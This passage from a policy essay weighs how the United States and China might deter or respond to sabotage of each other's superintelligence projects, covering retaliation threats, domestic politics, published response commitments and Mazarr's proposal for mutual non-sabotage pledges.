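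Wildeford and Delaney add that a saboteur might have more to fear from retaliation than the target has from sabotage. A 2018 US review of nuclear policy suggested that the country might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. If China believed this, it might prefer risking American superintelligence to sabotaging a US project. The United States could strengthen this deterrent by promising massive retaliation, hardening its projects and hiding their progress. Wildeford and Delaney admit that this would be risky, but they do not think it is obviously riskier than MAIM without clear rules.

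Domestic politics could distort the decision in either direction. Opponents might call a negotiated slowdown a surrender to blackmail, even if it served American interests. Fear of war might also push the government into a deal it should reject. A government can make concessions more easily if the public does not know it was forced to, which is one reason to expect more restraint after covert sabotage than after an open attack.

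American policy specialists seem inclined to punish sabotage with measures such as sanctions, which would not speed up the damaged project. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), an agenda for the AI security field, recommends that the United States commit itself to specific responses, such as economic sanctions and diplomatic consequences, if another state steals a model or attacks its AI infrastructure. The government would keep the detailed plans largely secret but publish a short statement to warn potential attackers. Such a commitment could discourage sabotage, but it would also make doing nothing or negotiating more embarrassing for a president.

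Mazarr would prefer that neither side face the choice. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and to arrive earlier in some fields than in others, so no single moment would give one country total control. He therefore proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also improve its intelligence on rival projects, invest enough to avoid falling far behind, and make its AI industry and wider society more resilient.

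If Mazarr is right about the pace of change, the two governments would have little reason to sabotage each other, and a sabotaged project would have less need to make up lost time. But his plan depends on both sides sharing that view. He admits that the two governments trust each other too little for promises alone to remove their fears, and that a sudden advance could change their calculations. A promise not to sabotage would also be hard to check, because a careful saboteur would make the damage look like an ordinary fault.
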